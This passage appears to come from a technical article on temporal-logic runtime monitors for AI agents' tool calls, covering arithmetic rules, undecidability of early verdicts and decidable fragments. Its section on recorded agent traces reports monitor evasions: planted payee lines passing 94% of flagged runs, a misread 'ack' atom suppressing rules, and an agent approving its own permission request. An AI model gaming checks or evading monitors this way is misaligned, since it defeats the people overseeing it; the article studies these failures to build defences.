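```
pay(i, a) ∧ ¬∃t ( pay(i, a) ∧ O read(i, t) ∧ a ≤ t )
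```

The two formulas are equivalent. MonPoly checks a formula's form before it starts monitoring. It tries some rewriting of this kind automatically and, if that fails, reports the part that causes the problem.

An equation such as t = a + d can generate whichever value is missing. For example, if a and t are known, then d = t − a. Path containment, written `inside(p, d)`, can generate the directories d from a known path p because a path has finitely many ancestors, but it can't generate p from d because a directory can contain infinitely many possible paths.

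A sum can also be too low, because a table is a set and holds each row only once. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a 10,000-dollar limit on each user's withdrawals over 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 dollars on day 10 and again on day 30. If the table contains only the user and the amount, both withdrawals produce the row (Alice, 6000), and the sum is 6,000. The formula therefore includes the position of each withdrawal, so the two rows differ and the sum is correctly 12,000. An invoice rule that adds up instalments needs the same precaution, since instalments are often equal.

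### What a search costs

The next table shows the work of checking one proposed call when the trace contains 1,000 earlier values of each kind. A lookup is one search of a hash table by key, which takes roughly the same time however many entries the hash table has.

| Condition | Trying every value | With a suitable index |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is a known payee | 1,000 comparisons | 1 lookup |
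| a = t − d, with one total and one discount per invoice | 1,000,000 pairs | 2 lookups |
| a = t − d, for any total and any discount | 1,000,000 pairs | 1,000 lookups |
| The same, to within 2 cents | 1,000,000 pairs | 5,000 lookups |
| a is at most some approved cap | 1,000 comparisons | 1 comparison |
| `/srv/reports/july.csv` is inside some confirmed directory | 1,000 comparisons | 4 lookups |

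If the totals and discounts carry an invoice number, the monitor looks up the total and the discount for that invoice and subtracts. Without a shared key, any of the million pairs might match, but the monitor can avoid trying them all by solving the equation for t. For each discount d, it computes a + d and looks that number up among the totals, which takes 1,000 lookups. With a tolerance of two cents, it looks up the five amounts within two cents of a + d for each discount.

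A monitor that follows the formula strictly from left to right gets this saving only if the author puts the conditions in the right order:

```
1,000,000 rows:  ∃t ∃d ( O read(t) ∧ O approved(d) ∧ a = t − d )
1,000 rows:      ∃t ∃d ( pay(a) ∧ O approved(d) ∧ t = a + d ∧ O read(t) )
```

The first version combines every total with every discount before it checks the equation. The second pairs the one proposed payment with each of the 1,000 discounts, computes t for each pair, and keeps the pairs whose t is a recorded total.

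A rule without a shared key is also weak. Suppose the 1,000 totals are spread at random over the million possible amounts, in cents, up to 10,000 dollars. For a wrong payment of, say, 5,000 dollars, each of the 1,000 sums a + d has about a one in a thousand chance of matching a recorded total. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The rule would accept most wrong payments, so the invoice number matters even more for safety than for speed.

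To check that a payment is at most some approved cap, the monitor has to store only the highest cap, because a payment is at most some approved cap exactly when it is at most the highest one. If each cap expires after 24 hours, the highest may expire first, so the monitor must also store lower caps that expire later. It can discard a cap as soon as a later one is at least as high, because the later one also lasts longer.

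For the directory rule, the monitor lists the resolved path and its ancestors, then looks up each one among the confirmed directories. The path in the table has three names, so there are four candidates: the path itself, `/srv/reports`, `/srv` and `/`. The monitor still makes only four lookups if the user has confirmed 10,000 directories. It checks approved domains the same way, so `mail.example.com` takes three lookups: `mail.example.com`, `example.com` and `com`.

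### Infinite relations as automata

Basin and colleagues store infinite sets, such as all payments up to 24,000 cents, by representing each relation as a finite automaton. The automaton reads the values side by side, one character of each at a time, and accepts the combinations that belong to the relation. They call a collection of relations that can be represented this way an automatic structure. Applying "and", "or", "not" or a quantifier to automata produces another automaton, so rules can use these operators without the restrictions that finite tables impose.

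Addition fits into this scheme if the automaton reads numbers from the right. To check 20,400 + 3,600 = 24,000, it needs to remember only the carry:

| Column, from the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Discount | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | – |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Carry to the next column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The carry is always 0 or 1, so two states and a rejecting state are enough for numbers of any length. Multiplication by a constant is repeated addition, so the automata can also represent the rounding condition for a 15% discount.

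Checking a string prefix is even simpler. The automaton compares the path and the directory character by character from the left. If the directory ends first, the path's next character must be a slash. This checks path containment correctly for normalised paths, unless the directory is the root.

Finite automata cannot handle multiplication of two variables. If they could handle both addition and multiplication, a program could build an automaton for any polynomial equation and test whether it accepts anything. This would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve. Automata also cannot handle joining two unknown strings. To check p = d + "/" + z, an automaton would have to compare z with a part of p that starts later by the length of d. Because d can be arbitrarily long, an automaton with finitely many states cannot always remember the characters in between.

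This generality makes checking slower. Basin and colleagues wrote in 2017 that automata add significant overhead, and MonPoly uses finite tables. The 2008 paper also left open whether the bound on stored rows has a counterpart for automata.

### What current tools accept

MonPoly supports strings, integers and floating-point numbers, arithmetic functions, and operators for sums, counts and averages, which is enough to express the invoice rule in cents. VeriMon, whose monitoring algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, covers the same fragment of MFOTL, according to Kekatos and colleagues, and its terms also include arithmetic. WhyMon, which gives a proof with each verdict, started from a logic whose terms are only variables and constants. EnfGuard, which can both block and cause actions, added functions and aggregations.

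DejaVu is more limited because it can check whether two values are equal but not which is larger (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*). It therefore can't check a payment against a cap, and the invoice rule would need a tool that supplies the amount due.

The directory rule can run on any of these monitors if the program that writes the log does the string work. For every write, it records the fact `within(p, d)` for each ancestor d of the path, and the rule then needs only equality:

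```
G ∀p ( write(p) → ∃d ( O confirmed(d) ∧ within(p, d) ) )
```

The program must record the write and its `within` facts at the same position, or the two conditions never hold together and the monitor flags every write. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues warn of a related fault, in which a monitor reads the facts from one call as successive events and every time window that counts events becomes longer than intended.

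Recording only each directory's parent and leaving the rest to the formula wouldn't help, because a fixed formula can climb only a fixed number of levels and a path may have more. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use the same limitation to argue that no single MFOTL formula can express, for networks of arbitrary size, whether a record can reach a forbidden location.

### Monitors on recorded agent traces

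Two studies from 2026 ran these monitors on traces of agents' tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues used five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes things, switches off protection, moves money, sends data out or operates devices. They tested the rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu each flagged the final harmful step in 347 of the attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo's recorded runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

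The agreement between the monitors is some evidence that they are implemented correctly, but it tells us little about the value of temporal logic. STAC has almost no approvals and AgentDojo has none, so the rules mostly classify tools by name, and a list of keywords would have flagged the same calls.

The first classification used a badly chosen string atom, which the monitor evaluated exactly as written. The atom recognised approvals by searching the tool's name for text such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". The name `invite_user_to_slack` contains "ack", so each invitation counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

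MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 179,000 events per second on the STAC log and about 800,000 on a log from AgentDojo, using at most 14 megabytes of memory. The STAC log is so short that start-up time dominates its figures. The rules in this study use equality, comparisons with constants, and counts, but none relates two arguments by arithmetic, so we can't tell from these speeds how MonPoly would perform with a thousand totals and a thousand discounts.

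The researchers also showed how an attacker can corrupt the stored tables. The banking rule allowed transfers to any payee who had appeared in a structured field earlier in the trace. When the researchers planted one line in that format naming the attacker, 94% of the 403 flagged runs passed the check. They then accepted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had made, and none of the planted lines worked. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. For the invoice rule, `read(i, t)` should likewise come only from the result of a `read_invoice` call, not from a total quoted in an e-mail.

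The two groups got different results on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues used general rules, which flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. They conclude that most of these dangers lie in the meaning of the text, where structural rules can't detect them. Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% of the unsafe records with deterministic contracts, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Much of the gap is probably because their contracts can match patterns in text and were derived from R-Judge's own list of risks. Suitable string atoms can therefore find many of these cases, but new kinds of attack might not match the patterns.

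In the second study, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues combined rules about time, location and the content of text for agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys for armed forces. They replayed 65 tool calls from the evacuation scenarios 1,000 times each. Their own Python monitors, which ran inside the test program, took a mean of 5.2 microseconds per call, and 99% of calls took at most 13.3 microseconds. Calls that needed only a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds, while those that changed a location or a record's storage place took longer because the monitor had to search for a shortest path. They separately used MonPoly to check the rules about time, and it found the same six violations as their monitor. DejaVu found five because the rule it received had no time limits, so it missed a launch that came too late after the casualty report.

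These scenarios are small, with nine attacks and nine harmless traces in each military setting, all written by the researchers. Randomly generated variants revealed a faulty join that the handwritten traces had not exposed. Two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different keys, one using the partner organisation's name and the other its security domain, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel. The invoice rule would fail the same way if one tool wrote `INV-7` and another `inv-7`.

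The researchers also found that the agent could satisfy the rule by calling the tool that grants permissions and approving its own request. They now record who issued each permission and ignore those issued by the agent. In the invoice rule, the discount in `approved(i, d)` must therefore come from the manager's answer, not from an argument that the agent wrote.

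## Why arithmetic across steps makes early verdicts undecidable

Anticipatory monitoring also considers calls the agent has yet to make, so it can detect that a rule will inevitably be broken before any call breaks it. But no algorithm can do this in every case for rules that carry numbers from one call to the next, even if the only operations are adding one to a number and testing whether it is zero.

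### The four verdicts

After each call, a rule has one of four verdicts, which Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) define in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, following earlier work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. The verdict depends on the trace so far and on its possible finite continuations:

| Verdict | The trace so far | Its continuations |
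|---|---|---|
| Currently satisfied | satisfies the rule | at least one violates it |
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the rule | all satisfy it |
| Currently violated | violates the rule | at least one satisfies it |
| Permanently violated | violates the rule | all violate it |

The example trace from the beginning shows all four verdicts. The rule that the agent must eventually pay every invoice it reads is currently violated at position 0, when the agent has only read INV-7. From position 2 it is satisfied, but only currently, because the agent could still read another invoice and leave it unpaid. The rule that the user must confirm some directory is permanently satisfied from position 3. A different rule, the directory rule, becomes permanently violated if the write to the payroll file at position 5 goes ahead.

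For a rule that is doomed early, suppose the agent may pay INV-7 in instalments. The program that keeps the log records the total paid so far in a variable `paid`, which has a value at every position. This total must never fall, and at some point it must be exactly 20,400 cents:

```
Xw G ( paid ≥ prev(paid) )  ∧  F ( paid = 20400 )
```

Here `prev(paid)` is the value of `paid` at the previous position. This kind of reference is called a lookback. The operator Xw ("weak next") means the formula after it holds at the next position, if there is one. The comparison therefore starts at position 1, the first position with a predecessor. A stricter operator, X ("next"), also requires the next position to exist.

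| Position | Tool call | `paid` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-7")` | 0 | Currently violated |
| 1 | `pay(id = "INV-7", amount = 12000)` | 12000 | Currently violated |
| 2 | `pay(id = "INV-7", amount = 9000)` | 21000 | Permanently violated |

The total has never fallen, and the agent could still make more payments. But the total can now reach 20,400 only by falling, so every continuation breaks at least one part of the rule.

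### Verdicts and satisfiability

A temporal formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) shows that computing the four verdicts is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability. Suppose a program always returns the right verdict. For any formula φ that has no lookback at its first position, we can give the program the rule X φ and a trace with a single call. This trace violates the rule because it has no next position. If some trace satisfies φ, the agent could continue with those calls, so the verdict is "currently violated". If no trace does, the verdict is "permanently violated". We can therefore use the program to decide whether φ is satisfiable.

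If Xw replaces X, the single call satisfies the rule. The verdict is then "permanently satisfied" exactly when every trace satisfies φ, so telling the two satisfied verdicts apart is as hard as deciding whether every trace satisfies a formula.

Conversely, a monitor can compute all four verdicts if it can test formulas for satisfiability. After each call, the monitor of Winkler and colleagues rewrites the rule into the part that still has to hold, much as ContrAgent does. After the second instalment, this part is:

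```
paid ≥ 21000  ∧  Xw G ( paid ≥ prev(paid) )  ∧  F ( paid = 20400 )
```

The monitor also checks whether the rule would hold if the trace ended now. It wouldn't here, so the monitor tests whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula. If one does, the rule is currently violated. If none does, the rule is permanently violated. When the rule would hold, the monitor instead tests whether any continuation satisfies the negation of the remaining formula, and so could still break the rule.

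### A counter machine written as a formula

A two-counter machine is a numbered list of instructions that act on two non-negative integers, x and y. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't, and also determines which instruction comes next. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can simulate any computer program, although very slowly. If a program's memory is three numbers a, b and c, one counter can store them as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. Adding one to a then means doubling that counter, using the other as working space. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, so none can do so for every two-counter machine.

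This machine does the doubling. It starts at line 1 with x = 2 and y = 0, and leaves twice the original x in y:

1. If x = 0, go to line 4. Otherwise, subtract 1 from x and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to y and go to line 3.
3. Add 1 to y and go to line 1.
4. Halt.

To turn it into a formula, let the variable s hold the current line number. Each possible step becomes one condition that compares the values at a position with those at the previous one. Line 1 needs two conditions because its test has two outcomes:

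```
s = 1 ∧ x = 2 ∧ y = 0
∧ Xw G (
    ( prev(s) = 1 ∧ prev(x) = 0 ∧ s = 4 ∧ x = prev(x)     ∧ y = prev(y)     )
  ∨ ( prev(s) = 1 ∧ prev(x) > 0 ∧ s = 2 ∧ x = prev(x) − 1 ∧ y = prev(y)     )
  ∨ ( prev(s) = 2               ∧ s = 3 ∧ x = prev(x)     ∧ y = prev(y) + 1 )
  ∨ ( prev(s) = 3               ∧ s = 1 ∧ x = prev(x)     ∧ y = prev(y) + 1 ) )
∧ F ( s = 4 )
```

Only one trace satisfies this formula, and it is the machine's run:

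| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An agent could produce this trace by calling a ledger tool eight times with s, x and y as arguments.

We can translate every two-counter machine in the same way, and the resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts. If the machine halts, its run is a finite list of values for s, x and y. These values satisfy the first line of the formula at position 0 and one of the step conditions at every later position. The run ends at the halting line, so it also satisfies F(s = 4), or the equivalent for another halting line. Conversely, if a trace satisfies the formula, it begins with the machine's starting values. The values at each position allow only one step condition at the next, and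 that condition fixes all three new values. The trace therefore follows the machine's run step by step, and because it contains the halting line, the machine halts.

An algorithm that decided satisfiability for all such formulas would therefore decide which machines halt, which no algorithm can do. By the argument about X φ, no monitor can always return the right verdict either.

If we change line 3 of the example to add 1 to x instead of y, then x is back at 2 whenever the machine returns to line 1, and the machine never halts. The new rule is impossible to satisfy from the first call, although the agent can keep following the step conditions indefinitely. Because y keeps growing, no combination of values ever repeats, so a monitor can't detect the loop by waiting for a repeat. A person can see that x never reaches zero at line 1, but no general method can always find such a reason when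 one exists.

The formula only copies values, adds or subtracts one, and compares with constants. It involves no multiplication, unlike the undecidable problems with products of unknown integers. Allowing fractions doesn't make the problem decidable, because counters that start as whole numbers and change by one remain whole numbers.

Sometimes only one pair of verdicts is undecidable. This happens when rules can require one value to exceed another by at least a fixed amount but cannot set a maximum for the difference. Felli and colleagues point out that satisfiability is then decidable, so a monitor can recognise a rule that can no longer be satisfied. To recognise a permanently satisfied rule, the monitor has to test the rule's negation, and negating a minimum difference gives a maximum. For example, the negations of x − prev(x) ≥ 2 and prev(x) − x ≥ 0 together leave only x = prev(x) +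 1, which makes it possible to encode counters again.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Linear arithmetic and temporal logic are each decidable on their own. A solver can decide any question of linear arithmetic about a single moment. An LTLf formula has an automaton with finitely many states, so a monitor can label each state in advance with one of the four verdicts by checking which states are reachable from it.

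The two remain decidable together as long as no atom compares values at different positions. For example, G(x = y + y) tests every position separately, and the values at one position don't restrict those at the next. A solver can work out in advance which combinations of atoms are possible, and the temporal part can then treat each atom as a plain proposition. Geatti and colleagues prove that without references to other positions, their logic, LTLf modulo theories, can describe only the patterns of events that LTLf can.

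Such references let the logic express rules that LTLf can't, such as requiring a progress report at every even position while leaving the odd ones free. In LTLf modulo theories, a variable can start at zero and increase by one at each step, and the rule can require a report whenever its value is even. The variable can hold any integer, while a finite automaton stores only its current state.

In the instalment rule, this missing memory leads to a wrong verdict. The automaton is in the same state after a total of 12,000 as after a total of 21,000, because in both cases the total has never fallen and has not yet been 20,400. From this state, it can reach an accepting state if `paid` becomes 20,400 without falling, which is possible from 12,000 but not from 21,000. A monitor that used only the automaton would return "currently violated" both times, which is wrong after 21,000 because the rule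 can no longer be satisfied.

Felli and colleagues therefore add to each state a condition on the current values, which here is `paid` ≤ 20,400. But the search for these conditions may never end. Gianola and colleagues compute them backwards from the end of the trace. If every instalment must be exactly 6,000 cents, then for the total to reach 20,400, it must be 14,400 one payment earlier, 8,400 two payments earlier, 2,400 three payments earlier, then −3,600, and so on. The list of conditions never ends unless the rule excludes negative totals.

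### The tableau procedure

LTLf modulo theories comes with a procedure that finds a satisfying trace whenever there is one. Geatti and colleagues build a tree, called a tableau, whose branches are the different ways a trace might satisfy the formula. Each node contains a set of formulas that have to hold, and the procedure breaks them down as follows:

- "φ or ψ" splits the branch into one with φ and one with ψ.
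- F φ splits it into one where φ holds now and one where F φ has to hold at the next position.
- G φ stays on one branch. It becomes φ now, together with G φ at the next position if there is one.

Eventually a node contains only atoms and formulas about the next position, and so describes one complete position. The procedure then starts a new node with the carried-over formulas. It collects all the atoms on the branch and numbers their variables by position, so `paid = prev(paid) + 5100` at position 3 becomes `paid₃ = paid₂ + 5100`. These atoms form an ordinary arithmetic formula with no temporal operators, so an SMT solver can handle them. If they contradict each other, the procedure rejects the branch. If they are satisfiable and nothing requires a further position, it accepts the branch, and the solver's values are a satisfying trace.

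BLACK, the program that implements this procedure, avoids building the tree node by node. For traces with one position, then two, then three, it sends the solver two queries:

1. Can any branch get this far without a contradiction? If not, BLACK returns "unsatisfiable".
2. Can any branch end here with everything satisfied? If so, BLACK returns "satisfiable".

If neither query settles the matter, BLACK adds a position and tries again.

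Suppose the plan is to pay INV-7 in equal instalments of 5,100 cents:

```
paid = 0  ∧  Xw G ( paid = prev(paid) + 5100 )  ∧  F ( paid = 20400 )
```

The totals are 0, 5,100, 10,200, 15,300 and 20,400, so BLACK finds a satisfying trace after four payments. With instalments of 6,000, the total goes from 18,000 to 24,000, skipping 20,400. The second query then fails at every length, while the first always succeeds because a branch can keep postponing F(`paid` = 20400) without contradicting any arithmetic. BLACK therefore runs forever, although we can see after four payments that the plan has failed. Adding G(`paid` ≤ 20400) to the rule prevents this, but also forbids overpayment. The total of 24,000 then contradicts the rule, and BLACK returns "unsatisfiable".

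The procedure can also run forever on questions that are decidable. Geatti and colleagues give the example G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2), which is clearly unsatisfiable and has no lookback. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that cuts off endless branches, which guarantees an answer for several restricted classes of formulas.

### What a run that does not end means

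The tableau procedure makes satisfiability semi-decidable. If the agent can still satisfy a currently violated rule, the monitor will eventually confirm it. But the monitor may never be able to report that the agent can no longer satisfy the rule, which is the warning a deployer wants early. After the overpayment of INV-7, for example, the remaining formula is unsatisfiable, and the basic procedure never returns an answer.

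After ten minutes of searching, we can't tell whether a satisfying continuation is one call longer than those tried so far or doesn't exist. There is also no general way to calculate how long to search. If a program could compute from each formula a maximum length for its shortest satisfying trace, a monitor could try every length up to that maximum and, if none worked, report that the rule can no longer be satisfied. This would decide which counter machines halt, which no program can do.

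Even an unfinished run of BLACK can rule out short continuations. If it has tried every length up to 50 without success, no continuation of at most 50 calls can satisfy the rule. If the deployer ends every session before the agent can make more than 50 further calls, the rule can no longer be satisfied. Otherwise, the monitor needs a time limit and has to return "unknown" when time runs out.

Winkler and colleagues tested their monitor, which uses BLACK, on 36 pairs of an arithmetic rule and a trace, and it finished 32 within three minutes each. Two automata-based monitors finished 19 and 10, and most of their failures came while they were preparing the automaton and its conditions. Long traces can cause timeouts even when an answer exists. Geatti and colleagues had BLACK look for a trace in which a variable counts from 0 to N in steps of one, which took 4 minutes and 50 seconds for N = 2,590.

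Winkler and colleagues also ran thousands of tests on rules without arithmetic, where every question is decidable. In every test where their monitor timed out but the automaton succeeded, the final verdict was permanent. They suggest this is because proving that no satisfying trace exists is harder for BLACK than finding one. A timeout might therefore be weak evidence that the verdict is permanent, but it doesn't justify stopping an agent that may still be able to comply.

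### What remains computable

These results concern calls that the agent has not yet made. When all the values are known, a monitor can evaluate `paid = prev(paid) + 6000` with one addition and one comparison. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) shows the same contrast for a first-order temporal logic. Deciding whether a finite trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can always do it. But the question that an anticipatory monitor has to answer is undecidable, which the paper proves by a reduction from Post's puzzle about pairs of strings.

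A monitor with a time limit can therefore always report whether the trace so far satisfies the rule, but it may be unable to determine whether that verdict is permanent or could change with later tool calls.

Even that part is easy for the invoice rule and the directory rule. Both refer only to earlier calls, so every violation is permanent. Until one occurs, the rule is only currently satisfied, because the agent could still break it. The monitor can therefore return the correct verdict of the four from the recorded calls alone, without using a solver to check possible future calls.

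## Restrictions that make early verdicts computable

Computing an early verdict can run forever only if the search for conditions on the agent's numbers does, because a rule's automaton has a fixed number of states. Gianola and colleagues run this search backwards from the states in which a trace may end. If the search stops, their monitor returns the correct one of the four verdicts. Several restrictions on the rule guarantee that the search stops.

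### Working backwards from the end

The algorithm takes a rule without quantifiers. The rule uses a fixed list of variables, each with one value at every position.

1. Build an automaton for the rule. Each transition lists the atoms that the next values must make true or false, including any comparison with the current values.
2. Give every accepting state the condition "true", because a trace that ends there satisfies the rule.
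3. Take a transition that leads into a state with condition φ. Form the condition "some next values satisfy both the transition's atoms and φ", and rewrite it so that it mentions only the current values. Attach the result to the state where the transition starts, unless it is unsatisfiable or that state already has an equivalent condition.
4. Repeat step 3 until no new condition appears. Then join each state's conditions with "or". The resulting formula describes the values from which the trace can still end well.
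5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the non-accepting states. This gives the values from which the trace can still end badly.

While the agent runs, the monitor follows the automaton and checks the current values against the formula for the current state. In a non-accepting state, it uses the formula from step 4. If the values satisfy this formula, the rule is currently violated; otherwise, it is permanently violated. In an accepting state, the monitor uses the formula from step 5 to tell "currently satisfied" from "permanently satisfied" in the same way.

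The instalment rule, under which the total paid never falls and at some point is exactly 20,400 cents, is small enough to work through by hand:

```
Xw G ( paid ≥ prev(paid) )  ∧  F ( paid = 20400 )
```

After the first call, a simple automaton for this rule is in one of three states. It is in "Fallen" if the total has ever gone down. Otherwise, it is in "Reached" if the total has been 20,400 and in "Open" if it has not yet. Only "Reached" is accepting, so it starts with the condition "true". In the table, u stands for the next total.

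| Round | Transition | Condition with the next total u | Condition on the current total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open to Reached | ∃u ( u ≥ paid ∧ u = 20400 ) | paid ≤ 20400 |
| 2 | Open to Open | ∃u ( u ≥ paid ∧ u ≠ 20400 ∧ u ≤ 20400 ) | paid < 20400 |
| 3 | Open to Open | ∃u ( u ≥ paid ∧ u ≠ 20400 ∧ u < 20400 ) | paid < 20400, already found |

The transition from "Reached" to itself only gives "true" again, so the search stops. Joining the two conditions for "Open" gives `paid ≤ 20400`, so the monitor reports a permanent violation as soon as the agent pays more than that. No transition leads out of "Fallen", so it has no conditions and the rule is permanently violated there whatever the total. In "Reached", the total could still fall, so the rule is only currently satisfied.

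Step 3 depends on quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing "there is a u" with an equivalent one that doesn't mention u. This is always possible in linear arithmetic. The search can still go on forever if each round produces a new condition, as it does for equal instalments of 6,000 cents. The following restrictions ensure that the search ends.

| Restriction | A rule that meets it | A rule that does not |
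|---|---|---|
| No comparison across steps | In every payment call, amount plus discount equals the total | The total paid never falls |
| Comparisons only | The total paid never falls and reaches 20,400 | The amounts paid add up to exactly 20,400 |
| Bounded lookback | Each payment equals the one stored total minus the one stored discount | The amounts paid add up to exactly 20,400 |
| Finite summary | Bids in whole euros rise until one exceeds 500 | Instalments of 6,000 reach exactly 20,400 |
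| Acyclic lookups | Every invoice's vendor is in the same country as the previous one's | Requests go from each approver to that person's manager until they reach the director |
| Local finiteness | Each transfer goes to the main account of the previous account, until one reaches account X | The manager rule again |

### No comparison across steps

If each atom refers to only one position, a solver can rule out impossible combinations of atoms in advance. Felli and colleagues prove that the automaton's state alone then determines the verdict, so the monitor needs no conditions on the current values.

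These rules may use addition freely, which is enough for the unpaid invoice from the first section, with its limits on payments and discounts. If each payment call also states its discount, the monitor can use this rule once the agent has read the invoice:

```
F ( amount + discount = 24000 )  ∧  G ( amount ≤ 20000 ∧ discount ≤ 3600 )
```

The solver finds that no call can satisfy all three atoms at once, so no path leads to an accepting state. The monitor therefore reports a permanent violation before the agent tries to pay anything.

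### Comparisons without addition

Rules may compare values across steps if each atom is a monotonicity constraint, which compares only two variables or a variable with a constant. Over the rational numbers, eliminating a variable from these constraints never creates a new constant. For example, eliminating `u` from `paid ≤ u` and `u ≤ 20400` gives `paid ≤ 20400`. A rule has finitely many variables and constants, so only finitely many conditions can arise.

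Early verdicts are harder to compute over whole numbers than over the rationals because whole numbers have gaps. A whole number lies strictly between x and y only if y ≥ x + 2. If the rule requires another increase, the condition becomes y ≥ x + 3, and so on. Felli and colleagues avoid this endless list by starting the search from the current values and treating all differences above a limit as equal. The limit is the largest difference between any two numbers among zero, the rule's constants and the current values. The monitor therefore has to search again whenever the values change, whereas over the rationals one search works for every trace.

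Comparisons are enough for some real specifications. Felli and colleagues cite one for a magnetometer on a NASA drone, in which every arithmetic condition compares sensor values in this way.

A related class, which covers calendar rules, allows equality between whole-number variables, comparisons with constants, and statements about remainders. "Each weekly transfer falls on the same weekday as the previous one" belongs to this class because it only requires both day numbers to leave the same remainder when divided by seven, but "Each transfer comes exactly seven days after the previous one" does not, because it fixes the difference between the day numbers. Division by k has only k possible remainders, so elimination again produces finitely many conditions.

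### Bounded lookback

A rule can add numbers across steps and still have computable early verdicts if each value depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. To check this, we draw a computation graph for each path through the rule's automaton. The graph has a node for every variable at every position and an edge between two nodes if an atom mentions both. We then merge nodes connected by plain equalities such as `total = prev(total)`, because they hold the same value. The rule has K-bounded lookback if, in all of these graphs, every route that visits no node twice has at most K edges.

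For the invoice rule, suppose the agent handles one invoice per session, reads it at position 0 and receives a single discount at position 1. The log carries both values forward unchanged, and every payment must satisfy `amount = total − discount`. Double lines are equalities:

```
position      0         1         2         3

amount                            a₂        a₃
                                  |         |
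total         t₀ ====== t₁ ====== t₂ ====== t₃
                                  |         |
discount                d₁ ====== d₂ ====== d₃
```

The drawing leaves out the edge that each payment atom adds between its amount and the discount. After merging, all the totals become one node T and all the discounts become one node D. Payments connect only to T and D, and a route that doesn't repeat nodes can pass through each of those only once, so it has at most four edges, as in a₂–T–a₃–D–a₄. A call that breaks the rule can add a few more edges, but the automaton then has nothing left to check. This version of the invoice rule therefore has bounded lookback, however many payments the agent makes.

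A running total follows the rule `paid = prev(paid) + amount`:

```
position      0         1         2         3

amount                  a₁        a₂        a₃
                        |         |         |
paid          p₀ ------ p₁ ------ p₂ ------ p₃
```

No plain equality connects any two totals, so none of them merge. The route p₀–p₁–p₂–p₃ gets one edge longer with each payment, so no K is large enough for every session. If the rule also allows at most three instalments, the lookback becomes bounded, because the total stays the same at calls that aren't instalments and the nodes for those equal totals merge.

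The invoice rule can also lose the property if the agent may pay repeatedly while new totals and new discounts arrive alternately. The agent pays first with T₁ and D₁, then with T₁ and D₂, then with T₂ and D₂, and so on. These payments connect the values in a chain, D₁–T₁–D₂–T₂–D₃, which can grow without limit.

Bounded lookback guarantees that the search stops because it limits how many quantified variables each condition needs. With that limit, the rule's fixed set of atoms can form only finitely many different conditions. Geatti and colleagues point out that an algorithm can check whether a rule has K-bounded lookback for a given K, but that no algorithm can always tell whether a suitable K exists. A deployer can therefore test K = 10, for example, but a negative answer doesn't rule out a larger bound.

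The restriction excludes some rules that use only comparisons. `paid ≥ prev(paid)` also links each total to the next in an endless chain, yet the backward search for the instalment rule stopped after two new conditions.

### Finite summary

Felli and colleagues use a more general condition to derive their results for rules that compare values across steps. Their algorithm works forwards, recording for each state of the automaton how later values can relate to the agent's current values. For the instalment rule, one such relation is that the total is at most 20,400 now and exactly 20,400 later.

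A rule has a finite summary if these relations fall into finitely many classes and an algorithm can tell which relations share a class. Two relations may share a class only if they allow the same starting values and every further transition takes them to relations that also share a class. The limit on differences between whole numbers creates such classes. For example, with rising bids that must pass 500 euros, all differences above the limit fall into one class.

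Equal instalments of 6,000 cents have no finite summary if the rule doesn't limit the total. After n payments, the relation is `paid = start + 6000·n`. For each n, a different starting total makes the next payment bring the total to exactly 20,400, so no two of these relations can share a class.

The backward search can also stop for a rule outside all the named classes, as it does for these instalments if the total must stay between 0 and 20,400. So the monitor can run the search with a time limit even without a proof that the search will stop.

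### Lookups in a database

Some rules look up facts about an argument, such as an invoice's vendor or the vendor's country. Gianola and colleagues treat each column of a table as a function, so `country(vendor(i))` is the country of the vendor that issued invoice i.

Quantifier elimination needs an extra assumption here. Whether some invoice comes from vendor v depends on the database, so the search can't determine it from v alone. The algorithm assumes that known rows never change but that later calls may reveal new ones. A later call could then always reveal a suitable invoice, so the condition becomes "true". A model completion, which is a theory that adds enough possible elements to the original one to make quantifier elimination work, justifies this step.

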